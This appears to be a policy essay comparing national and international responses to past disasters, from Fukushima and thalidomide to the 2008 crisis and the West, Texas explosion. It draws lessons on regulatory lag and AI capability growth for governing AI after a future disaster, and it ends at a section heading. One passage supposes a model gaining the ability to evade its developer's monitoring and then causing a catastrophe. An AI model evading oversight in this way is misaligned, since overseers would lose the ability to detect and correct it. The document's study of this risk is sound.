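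*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) compares 12 democracies over the two years after the accident. It suggests that policy is more likely to change when intense protest agrees with public opinion and has the backing of major political allies. Protest is more likely to become intense where opponents already have organisations and a dispute to join. These hypotheses come from the 12 cases, so they still need testing on others. They fit Germany and Britain well, and they imply that AI campaigners' work before a disaster could matter as much as the disaster itself.

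An independent regulator can make a halt less likely. Britain's chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, quickly reviewed the Fukushima accident and found "no reason for curtailing the operation of nuclear power plants". He noted that the tsunami was far beyond anything Britain could expect, and that the British regulator was independent of industry and government. Skea and colleagues think this review helped prevent a decisive turn in public opinion. Greenpeace called it a rushed report meant to approve new plants. Japan had no independent regulator to reassure people, because the ministry responsible for safety also promoted the industry.

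But a trusted regulator was not enough to keep Germany's reactors open. The country's own stress-test report found them highly robust against natural disasters and equipment failures, much as Weightman had found Britain's, but by then parliament had already decided to close them. The technical advice was reassuring in both countries, so it cannot explain why Germany gave up nuclear power and Britain did not. Merkel's stated reason was that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not prevent such an accident, Germany had to reconsider whether to use nuclear power at all. An AI regulator's finding that domestic systems are safe might likewise calm the public in one country but not in another.

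### Economic dependence and legal powers

Countries' dependence on nuclear power does not predict their responses in a simple way. In 2009, nuclear power supplied 30% of Japan's electricity, 27% of Germany's and 21% of Britain's. Of the three, Britain depended on it least and was the only one to keep a clear commitment to new reactors. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, which would have made a phase-out like Germany's extremely expensive.

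The availability of substitutes explains more. Closing eight reactors cut Germany's electricity production by about 32 terawatt-hours in 2011. Extra renewable power replaced 60% of this, and lower net exports covered the rest. Winter argues that politicians could follow public opinion because the supply looked secure and the power companies had other business, including subsidised renewable energy. But he doubts that Germany would have decided to leave nuclear power without the shocks of Chernobyl and Fukushima. Uekoetter (2012) describes the decision as the last step in a long farewell to nuclear power.

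Japan had fewer alternatives. It imported more coal and gas, and people in the Tokyo area cut their electricity use by 16% in the summer of 2011. The country managed without most of its reactors for years, which shows that a government can tolerate a large economic cost after a disaster at home. But the cost continued as the memory of the accident faded, and gave later governments a reason to restart the reactors.

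Legal powers had more influence on how each country acted than on whether it wanted to act. In the United States, the NRC could issue binding orders by itself. China's central government could stop and resume approvals without a parliamentary vote. In Japan, prefectural governors had no general legal veto over restarts, but companies and ministers usually waited for their consent. In May 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan also asked the operator of the Hamaoka plant to shut it down, and the operator complied even though the request was not legally binding.

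The same factors could lead countries to respond differently to an AI disaster. A country with no major AI company might restrict advanced models because it would lose little by doing so, much as Italy rejected nuclear power when it had no operating reactors. The countries where the largest developers work, whose restrictions would do the most good, would lose more revenue and perhaps military advantages as well.

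### Do severity and proximity predict the response?

Neither the harm a country suffered from Fukushima nor its distance from the disaster explains its response well. Japan, which suffered the most harm, restarted some of its reactors, while Germany, roughly 9,000 kilometres away, closed all of its own. South Korea, a close neighbour of Japan, kept building new ones. Chien, in *Policy Change or Policy Intractability in Post-Crisis Landscape?*, found no change in nuclear policy in the United States, France or India, but reversals in Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy. Taiwan is the closest of those six to Japan, but India, the next closest, kept its policy while Switzerland and Italy reversed theirs.

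Proximity may still matter if it means more than physical distance. Wiener and Balleisen both include similarities in technology, while Balleisen adds similarities in institutions and Wiener adds affinity. By these measures, Fukushima was close to Germany because Japan and Germany were both rich democracies with advanced engineering. British officials could present the accident as remote by pointing to geography and to Japan's weak regulator. But governments partly choose which similarities to emphasise. Unless researchers measure proximity before the response, they may call a disaster "close" simply because a country reacted to it.

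Severity explains differences between disasters better than it explains differences between countries. In *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013), an earlier version of the 31-country study of reactor construction, Csereklyei estimated in one model that Chernobyl's worldwide effect was more than three times that of Three Mile Island. The effect of Three Mile Island was too small to distinguish from zero. Csereklyei guessed that Fukushima's effects would be strongest and last longest near the accident, which fits Japan but not Germany.

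Sweden fits both explanations especially poorly. Three Mile Island was a mild accident on another continent, but it led to a Swedish referendum in 1980 and a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010. Chernobyl was far worse and spread radioactive fallout over Sweden. Yet the governing coalition did not speed up the phase-out despite immense public pressure, according to research by Daniel Nohrstedt that Csereklyei reviews. Sweden did not complete the phase-out. Nohrstedt attributes the 1980 referendum largely to politicians' short-term interests.

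In the thalidomide disaster, too, a country with little direct harm acted first. The United States had few cases but tightened its drug law in 1962. Britain had hundreds of affected children and West Germany had thousands, but both took much longer to pass laws requiring companies to get approval before selling a drug.

Britain began with a voluntary scheme in January 1964, under which drug companies promised not to test a new medicine on patients or sell it without clearance from an expert committee. The companies largely cooperated, which made legislation less urgent. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and its licensing system started in 1971, ten years after thalidomide came off the British market.

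West Germany had passed its first national medicines law in 1961, just before doctors identified thalidomide as the cause of the birth defects. It required companies to register their drugs but not to prove them safe and effective. Parliament added testing requirements in 1964 but did not require full approval before sale until it passed a new law in 1976, which took effect in 1978. By then European Community rules also required member states to authorise medicines, so thalidomide was not the only reason for the change.

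Unlike the United States, Britain and West Germany had to create an approval system, and neither parliament had a bill like Kefauver's close to passing. For AI, this suggests that the country an accident hurts most could easily respond later than one it did not harm. It also means that if the worst-hit country did not pass a law quickly, this would not prove that the disaster had no effect.

### When several countries build the same technology

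Germany got much of the safety benefit of closing its reactors even though other countries kept theirs, because a nuclear accident does most of its damage near the plant. Fallout from foreign reactors could still reach Germany, and Winter notes that Germany cannot impose its own safety standards on reactors elsewhere in the European Union if they meet the common European ones.

Restrictions in one country can also encourage companies to look for a more welcoming government elsewhere. The German companies RWE and E.ON gave up their joint plan to build reactors in Britain while dealing with Germany's nuclear phase-out. The Japanese company Hitachi, whose prospects in Japan were now poor, bought the project in 2012 but later abandoned it because of the cost.

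Stopping dangerous AI development in one country would protect its people much less than closing nuclear reactors does, because an AI system built elsewhere could still cause a catastrophe there. If the United States stopped training dangerous models and China did not, or the reverse, people in both countries would still face the risk. The government that stopped might also fear giving its rival a lasting economic or military lead. Germany had little reason to think that closing its reactors would make France or Britain a military threat.

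A national response can still be useful despite international competition. Few companies can train the most powerful models, so a halt in the country with the leading companies could give everyone more time. Other countries might follow, as aviation authorities did after China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. But those authorities could ground the aircraft without their countries losing a strategic race, and the United States, where it was built, was among the last to act. Stopping dangerous AI would require something closer to an agreement among the countries that could build it.

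### When disasters have led to international agreements

Disasters have sometimes produced such agreements quickly. A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 points to five conditions that make one more likely:

- the cause of the harm is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the main countries' interests are reasonably well aligned;
- a workable solution is already available;
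- an established institution can bring governments together and draft the text.

Adding Fukushima gives five cases:

| Event | Conditions present or missing | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Clear cause, but no harm across borders | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Most conditions present | A binding treaty to cut ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987 |
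| Chernobyl, 1986 | Most conditions present | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Clear cause and an existing institution, but limited harm abroad | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19 | Harm everywhere, but a disputed cause and rival interests | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

Chernobyl shows how much an existing institution can speed up an international response. Swedish workers detected the fallout two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union had admitted anything was wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had both Cold War blocs as members, along with technical experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty, so governments didn't first have to agree on where to negotiate. By September 1986 they had adopted one convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and another on providing help.

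However, neither convention made reactors safer or required anyone to close one. Governments agree much more readily to tell their neighbours about an accident than to give up a valuable technology. An AI treaty modelled on the Chernobyl conventions could require governments to report dangerous incidents and still let every company keep building more powerful systems. Such a treaty would be too weak by the standard of the countercase.

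The ozone agreement is a better precedent for actual restrictions. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, but industry resisted strict controls for years. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made the danger more urgent, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. By then the United Nations Environment Programme had set up a forum for talks, and DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, had come to support international limits because it expected to profit from substitutes.

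The Protocol started with modest cuts that governments could strengthen later. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that didn't join, which reduced the advantage of staying out. Governments later added a fund to help poorer countries comply. AI negotiators could copy parts of this design, for example by limiting sales of advanced chips to countries that rejected the rules. Finding an equivalent of DuPont's substitutes would be harder, since a company would need to believe it could earn as much from safer systems as from the ones it gave up.

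COVID-19 did the most harm of the five, but rivalry slowed international agreement. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in May 2025. The treaty gives the World Health Organization no power to enforce it, and governments left the details of sharing dangerous pathogens for later talks. The dispute over the origin of the virus added to mistrust between the United States and China, the two countries whose cooperation an AI agreement would need most.

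These are famous cases, and the conditions overlap. Governments discover whether their interests align partly by negotiating, so alignment is easy to find in cases that ended in a treaty. The conditions are therefore more useful for deciding what to prepare than for predicting the outcome. AI has no body with the IAEA's combination of technical staff, broad membership and experience of drafting treaties. Governments could create one before a disaster, and they could also work out how to verify that a rival had stopped training a dangerous model. Without verification, even two frightened governments might both keep training for fear that the other would cheat.

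## How long does binding regulation take after a disaster?

Germany shut its oldest reactors within days of the Fukushima accident, but its last ones ran for another 12 years. The length of the regulatory lag (the time from a disaster, or from its becoming public, to a binding rule) depends on which of four steps the clock stops at:

- **Emergency order:** officials use powers they already have to stop or restrict the activity.
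- **Statute:** the legislature passes a law in response.
- **Detailed rule:** an agency or a treaty sets out what operators must do.
- **Full compliance:** the last existing operators have to meet the main requirement.

### Ten cases

| Disaster | Emergency order | Statute | Detailed rule | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, April 1912 | None | July 1912 (3 months) | January 1914 (21 months) | 1933 (21 years) |
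| Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | October 1937 (within a week) | June 1938 (8 months) | Not needed | June 1938 (8 months) |
| Grand Canyon, June 1956 | None | August 1958 (26 months) | May 1958 (23 months) | No clear date |
| Thalidomide, July 1962 | None | October 1962 (3 months) | January 1963 (6 months) | 1984 (22 years) |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | May 1979 (6 weeks) | June 1980 (15 months) | August 1980 (17 months) | February 1982 (3 years) |
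| Bhopal (US rules), December 1984 | None | October 1986 (22 months) | February 1992 (87 months) | May 1997 (12 years) |
| *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | None | August 1990 (17 months) | August 1992 (41 months) | January 2015 (26 years) |
| Financial crisis, September 2008 | September 2008 (3 days) | July 2010 (22 months) | December 2013 (63 months) | July 2015 (7 years) |
| Fukushima (Germany), March 2011 | March 2011 (3 days) | August 2011 (5 months) | Not needed | April 2023 (12 years) |
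| Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 | March 2019 (4 months) | December 2020 (26 months) | November 2020 (25 months) | November 2020 (2 years) |
| **Median** | **About a week** | **16 months** | **24 months** | **12 years** |

Some of these dates depend on the choice of event. The thalidomide count starts with the *Washington Post* story and ends with the year by which the FDA had nearly finished reviewing older drugs. For Three Mile Island, the emergency order shut down other reactors from the same manufacturer, the statute made emergency plans a condition of new licences, and the compliance date is the deadline for installing warning sirens. The 737 MAX count starts with the first crash, and the grounding came three days after the second.

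The median for statutes is fairly stable under different choices, such as when to start counting. If we counted from November 1961, when Widukind Lenz identified the cause, the thalidomide law would have taken 11 months instead of three, and the median would still be 16 months.

A more serious problem is that these cases are well known, most of them because a law followed. Each median also leaves out the cases that never reached that step, so the one-week median covers only the five disasters after which officials used emergency powers. COVID-19, Deepwater Horizon, East Palestine and Equifax led to no major law to prevent a repeat. Adding those four to the ten would raise the median wait for a statute to 22 months, and a representative sample might well give a longer wait.

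### The *Titanic*, Bhopal and the financial crisis

When the *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912, it had lifeboat places for only about half the people on board. This was legal because British rules based the number of boats on a ship's tonnage and had not kept up with the size of new liners. Shipping lines added boats within weeks. In July the United States required large passenger ships to keep a radio operator on duty at all hours, because a nearby ship had missed the *Titanic*'s distress calls after its only operator went to bed.

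International rules took much longer. In January 1914, governments signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which required lifeboat places for everyone on board. It was due to take effect in July 1915, but the First World War prevented that. Some countries applied parts of it on their own. A second convention, signed in 1929, came into force in 1933.

Bhopal shows how slowly a foreign disaster can lead to safety rules at home. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in the Indian city, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. In August 1985, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress passed a law in October 1986 that required companies to disclose their hazardous chemicals and help local officials plan for emergencies, but it did not set rules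 for preventing leaks.

Congress did not order prevention rules until November 1990, a year after an explosion at a Texas chemical plant killed 23 workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued its rule in February 1992 and gave plants until May 1997 to finish analysing their hazards. A separate Environmental Protection Agency rule, meant to protect people living nearby, took effect for existing plants in June 1999, more than 14 years after Bhopal.

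The 2008 financial crisis produced both very fast and very slow responses. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Three days later, the Securities and Exchange Commission temporarily banned investors from betting against the shares of financial companies. President Barack Obama signed the main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010. But the Act left regulators to write several hundred rules, and about a third were unfinished five years later.

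The Volcker rule, one of the best-known parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, stops banks from trading for their own profit. Five agencies had to agree on its text. They did so in December 2013 and gave banks until July 2015 to comply, though some got longer to sell certain investments.

### What shortens the lag

All five emergency orders in the table relied on powers that officials already had or, in Germany, believed they had. Without such powers, the quickest binding response is a new statute, and the fastest one in the table took three months.

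Regulation also comes faster when legislators can adapt an existing bill or earlier law. Kefauver's drug bill was already before the Senate when the thalidomide story broke, and Germany returned to a policy it had adopted in 2002. Congress also had an oil spill bill ready when the *Exxon Valdez* disaster happened, but needed 17 months to settle the remaining disputes.

The third advantage is a remedy simple enough to state in the law itself. "Keep a radio operator on duty" and "close this reactor by this date" need little further explanation. The Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, was harder to write because banks also trade for their customers, and regulators had to define the difference.

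By this standard, a temporary ban on training AI models above a certain size would be quick to write. A law requiring developers to show that a model is safe would take longer to apply, because regulators would first have to decide what counts as adequate evidence, and developers and their critics could argue about that for years.

### What lengthens it

Balleisen observes that regulation after a crisis often takes a decade or more because the causes and remedies are complicated. The compliance dates in the table fit this, though most of the laws passed much sooner.

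Even an established regulator with strong powers can be slow. After the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, the NRC began a research programme but did not issue new fire safety rules until 1980. Most American agencies have to consult on new rules much as the FAA does, which gives companies several chances to object.

Companies can then go to court. The Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC to make oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. The SEC adopted a rule in 2012, and a federal court threw it out the next year. The agency issued a second version in 2016, which Congress cancelled in 2017. It issued a third in December 2020, ten years after the law passed.

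Phase-in periods account for the longest lags, but they can make a response look slower than it was. The 1990 oil spill law let the last single-hulled tankers operate until 2015, but it required double hulls on newly ordered tankers almost at once and retired the older ones in stages. Germany likewise closed eight of its 17 reactors immediately. Much of the safety benefit therefore came well before the final deadline.

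AI rules could follow the same pattern, applying immediately to new models while older ones stayed in use. Such a rule could achieve most of its intended effect if the greatest danger came from models that developers had not yet trained, but it would be much less effective if the dangerous model was already in use.

### A standing AI incident regime

One way to shorten the lag is to give an agency the necessary powers before a disaster. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a three-phase US law that would do this for publicly released frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems).

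Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training attack critical infrastructure. If the developer then found a user getting the model's help to attack an electrical substation, it would have to report this even if the attack failed.

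The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" harms such as death or major disruption of infrastructure. Ortega points out that a developer's staff might be unable to judge this quickly if, for example, nobody on duty understood water systems. Writing down in advance how an event could lead to such harms would settle much of the question and save time in an emergency.

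In the second phase, the developer would notify the agency as soon as it discovered an incident, and always within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate other companies and officials to contain the harm. In the third phase, the agency could examine the model and the developer's records to find the cause, then order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards, including those that had no incident.

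Other industries already have similar deadlines. Airlines must report accidents to the NTSB immediately. Nuclear plants must notify the NRC within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to tell the NIH that an organism has escaped containment. These rules also cover near misses. In 2024, a Connecticut nuclear plant reported that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of an imminent meltdown.

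Fast notification would help most when a company knows about a danger long before the government does. By itself, it would do little to shorten the 16-month wait for a statute. The power to order changes is more important, because it could let an agency act without a new law. Officials might still move slowly, as the NRC did after Browns Ferry and the FAA did after the first 737 MAX crash.

The proposal leaves some large gaps. It covers publicly released systems, so a company would not have to report a serious accident with an internal model, although Ortega notes that developers could also write safety cases for internal use. Ortega leaves for later research how the regime should apply to models that people can download and run themselves. Developers would also have a reason to make as few claims as possible, since every claim creates something to report. Ortega suggests that the agency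 could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

Congress would also have to pass the law before the disaster, because a law passed afterwards would shorten only the response to the next one.

### How far could AI advance during the lag?

If a measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) over a lag of *L* months. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. With a doubling time of four months, the measure would grow by a factor of 2^(17/4), or about 19, in the same period.

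The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model has about an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than the expert.

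METR (2026) reported that in its original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is closer to four months.

Progress may have sped up again at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR staff spent 11 weeks there in 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. It roughly guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

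That estimate uses a different measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores. Converting it into a doubling time requires the assumption that time horizons speed up by the same proportion. On that assumption, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months. The table applies all three doubling times to the median lags:

| Step | Median lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
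|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 1 week | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.08 times |
| Statute | 16 months | 5 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| Detailed rule | 24 months | 11 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The last column is the least reliable because small differences in the doubling time compound over a year or two. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of about twice. That would reduce the growth during a 16-month lag from 256 times to just under 50. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in capability and no lasting change in the rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most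 informative.

The table also assumes that AI development continues throughout the lag. An emergency order that stopped the training of more powerful models within a week, and stayed in force until a law replaced it, would hold growth in the countries it covered to a few per cent at any of these speeds. Germany used its 2011 suspension in this way during the lag before its law. An order that only took a model off the market would not have the same effect, because the company could keep training its successor.

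### What the time horizon measures

A time horizon 16 times longer does not make a model 16 times as capable or as dangerous. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Most jobs are messier and depend on knowledge that a newcomer lacks, and METR has found that models do worse under those conditions.

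Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons are not equally difficult either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The longest horizons are the most uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had timed human experts on only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concerns the same difficulty.

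The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human experts took. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Such an error largely cancels out of the lag calculation, which depends only on the growth rate. An error that grew with task difficulty would not cancel out, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used stronger experts on its harder tasks.

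A more basic objection is that benchmarks may be a poor measure of how AI performs in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap matters for the lag calculation only if it changes, and Naam found that it was widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If so, the growth factors in the table are too high for practical research.

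Even if we could measure a model's capability perfectly, we wouldn't know how dangerous it was. A model might need one particular ability, such as evading its developer's monitoring, before it could cause a catastrophe. If models were close to gaining that ability when the first disaster happened, a fivefold increase in capability during a 16-month wait for legislation could give it to them. If they were far from gaining it, governments might have time to finish even a slow set of rules.

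## Do rules made after a crisis address the right danger, and do they last?

A rule passed in time can still fail if it addresses the wrong danger or lapses too soon. The 1962 drug law's main new requirement, proof that a drug works, would probably not have kept thalidomide off the market. Some critics think laws passed in a crisis usually fit the problem badly. Others reply that governments rarely regulate powerful industries at any other time, and that a bigger problem is how quickly those industries weaken the rules.

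### Availability cascades and Love Canal

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (2007, first published in 1999), Kuran and Sunstein argue that this habit can help turn a local worry into a national law. People who know little about a risk adopt the beliefs that others express, and some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Both reactions make the danger more prominent, so still more people find it plausible. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an "availability cascade" and the activists who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

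Their main example is Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste in the abandoned canal, covered it with soil and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school and houses were later built there. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and newspapers began to report residents' fears. Tests of nearby basements found low levels of carcinogens, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening.

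Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, went door to door organising her neighbours. Her group later carried coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who faced a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families. Some scientists soon suggested that officials had exaggerated the danger, but anyone who said so risked looking like part of a cover-up. In May 1980 the press reported a leaked study, not yet peer-reviewed, that had found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. President Carter then ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic waste sites. The EPA had been drafting such a law before the story broke, but Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to getting it passed.

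By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the clean-up. Kuran and Sunstein cite follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and argue that campaigns for better diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less money. Later evidence is more mixed. In 2011, state researchers reported that babies born at Love Canal before the evacuation were premature more often than expected. Superfund also covers sites across the country, so its value does not depend on how dangerous one neighbourhood was.

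The mismatch is clearer after TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996. A White House commission proposed new defences against terrorism within 45 days of its creation, and President Bill Clinton signed most of them into law within another month. One estimate put the direct cost to taxpayers at $400 million a year. But an exploding fuel tank had caused the crash, and the rule that addressed it took 12 years. The security measures did address a real danger, since terrorists exploited weak airport security in 2001, but the crash had provided no evidence of it.

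Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They want to give officials more protection from sudden public pressure and to make more use of peer review and cost-benefit analysis. Those safeguards work best for familiar hazards such as pesticides, where scientists can estimate how many people will fall ill, but nobody has comparable figures for a catastrophe caused by AI.

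### Romano's iron law and Coffee's reply

The law professor Roberta Romano makes a similar argument about finance in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*. She says legislators in a crisis feel compelled to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt proposals already prepared for a different problem. Ready proposals help a law pass during a policy window, but Romano thinks they also make it poorly suited to the crisis. She adds that the law is then very hard to repeal, and calls this pattern the "iron law" of American financial regulation.

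One of Romano's examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies. The Act required independent audit committees and limited the other services auditors could sell to their clients. Reformers had wanted these measures for years, but Romano found little research showing that they improved companies' performance or prevented bad audits. She adds that the measures apparently did not help banks survive the 2008 crisis, though that is a harsh test for a law about accounting.

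The Dodd-Frank Act is 848 pages long, compared with 37 for the main banking law of 1933. Within a year, regulators had missed 104 of its deadlines for new rules. Romano suspects that Congress leaves so much rulemaking to agencies partly so that it can blame them if the policy fails.

As a remedy, she proposes sunset clauses, which would make crisis laws expire on a set date unless Congress renewed them. Congress would then have to review each law once it knew more. She would also let regulators grant exemptions and test rules on a small scale first.

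Romano (2024) later tested her theory statistically and found that financial crises were associated with new legislation, and that crisis laws differed significantly from other laws in their regulatory impact. Trebbi (2024) objected in a response that she had counted only three banking crises between 1915 and 2016, while a broader definition would give 12 financial crises. He also questioned her use of a law's text to measure how strict it was, and called her conclusions about welfare speculative. Her evidence that crises lead to laws is therefore stronger than her evidence that those laws do harm.

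John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, agrees that financial reform usually follows a crisis, but he doesn't think this is a reason to discourage it. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) relies on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, well-funded groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Banks can organise far more easily than millions of investors can. A crisis briefly reverses the advantage because politicians can win support by acting for the larger group. Once the crisis passes, the industry regains its influence, regulators enforce the law less firmly, and legislators start to cut it back. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "regulatory sine curve".

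In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) found that financial regulation weakened unusually fast after the 2008 crisis. Regulators loosened the Volcker rule and never adopted the planned limits on bankers' incentive pay. Congress raised the size at which a bank faced the closest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. By contrast, the laws passed after the 1929 crash lasted largely intact for about 50 years. Coffee suggests that the public understood those laws better and had clearer villains to blame. Few voters understand rules meant to stop one bank's collapse from spreading, and many people like easy credit. Limits on dangerous AI could lose support in the same way, because voters would notice delays to useful products but not the catastrophes that the limits prevented.

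Romano and Coffee draw opposite lessons from the part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that made auditors check companies' internal financial controls. These checks proved too expensive for smaller companies. Romano stresses that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies, while Coffee stresses that the body overseeing auditors relaxed its standard in 2006, only four years after the Act passed. Both are right, because a statute can be hard to change while the detailed rules under it are easy to weaken.

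A sunset clause would help if bad laws survive through inertia, as Romano believes. If Coffee is right, it would help the industry, because the vote on renewal would come when few voters were paying attention. A law could instead require a review but stay in force. Opponents would then need a majority to repeal it, whereas under a sunset clause they would only need to block renewal.

### The issue-attention cycle

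The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1972 why public interest in a problem fades even when nobody has solved it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, a 1985 test of his theory, lists his five stages:

1. The problem exists, but few members of the public have noticed it.
2. People discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it.
3. They realise how much real progress would cost.
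4. Their interest gradually declines.
5. The problem leaves the centre of public attention, often without a solution.

The third stage matters most for Coffee's argument, because an industry that can persuade people the remedy costs too much has little need to deny the danger. But the 1985 study also found that governments reorganised and created agencies mostly during the peak of public concern or just after it. A new agency may outlast that concern if later governments allow it.

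### West, Texas and the chemical accident rule

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser company in West, a small town in Texas, set off an explosion of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three other people. It also injured more than 260 people and damaged over 150 buildings away from the site, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2019).

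A 1996 EPA rule already required companies to plan for accidents involving certain dangerous chemicals, but ammonium nitrate was not on the list. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the rule covered the West plant only because the plant also stored ammonia, so its accident plan covered an ammonia leak but not an explosion.

President Barack Obama ordered a review of chemical safety less than four months after the explosion. What followed appears in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026):

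| Date | President | Change to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Obama | Tightened, with outside audits, studies of safer technology and more coordination with emergency services |
| December 2019 | Trump | Most of the new prevention requirements repealed |
| March 2024 | Biden | Tightened again, with some of the same requirements |
| February 2026 | Trump | Proposal to repeal or weaken many of the 2024 changes |

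The 2017 rule came 45 months after the explosion, a week before Obama left office, and it still did not cover ammonium nitrate. In January 2016, the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, had recommended adding the chemical. The EPA told the board that it planned no immediate action, and in March 2019 the board closed the recommendation, classing the EPA's response as unacceptable. Better coordination with emergency services did address one failing at West, where most of the dead were responders. But the rule would still not have covered a similar plant that stored only ammonium nitrate.

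The tightened rules also had little time to work. Companies had until 2021 to meet the main prevention requirements of the 2017 rule, but the EPA repealed them in 2019. The corresponding deadlines in the 2024 rule fall in May 2027. The EPA now says it wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that they reduce accidents. Requirements that have never taken effect cannot produce such data, although similar state programmes might.

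The EPA estimates that its 2026 proposal would save about $235 million to $240 million a year, mostly because fewer plants would have to adopt safer technology. In *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, counts more than 2,800 accidents and 113 deaths since 2004 at plants covered by the rule. Those figures show that accidents continue, but not how many the disputed requirements would prevent. In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in 2026, and in late September Earthjustice still called the change a proposal.

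Coffee's theory explains only part of this history. Industry groups did petition against the 2017 rule, but the policy changed direction each time the other party won the presidency. The 2024 tightening came from a new president's environmental priorities rather than renewed alarm about West. The 1996 rule has lasted 30 years. Companies had complied with it for decades, while the later additions were vulnerable because they were still mostly plans when the next president took office. An AI law would be vulnerable in the same way if it left its main requirements to later rules and gave companies several years to comply.

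### Would AI rules address the right danger?

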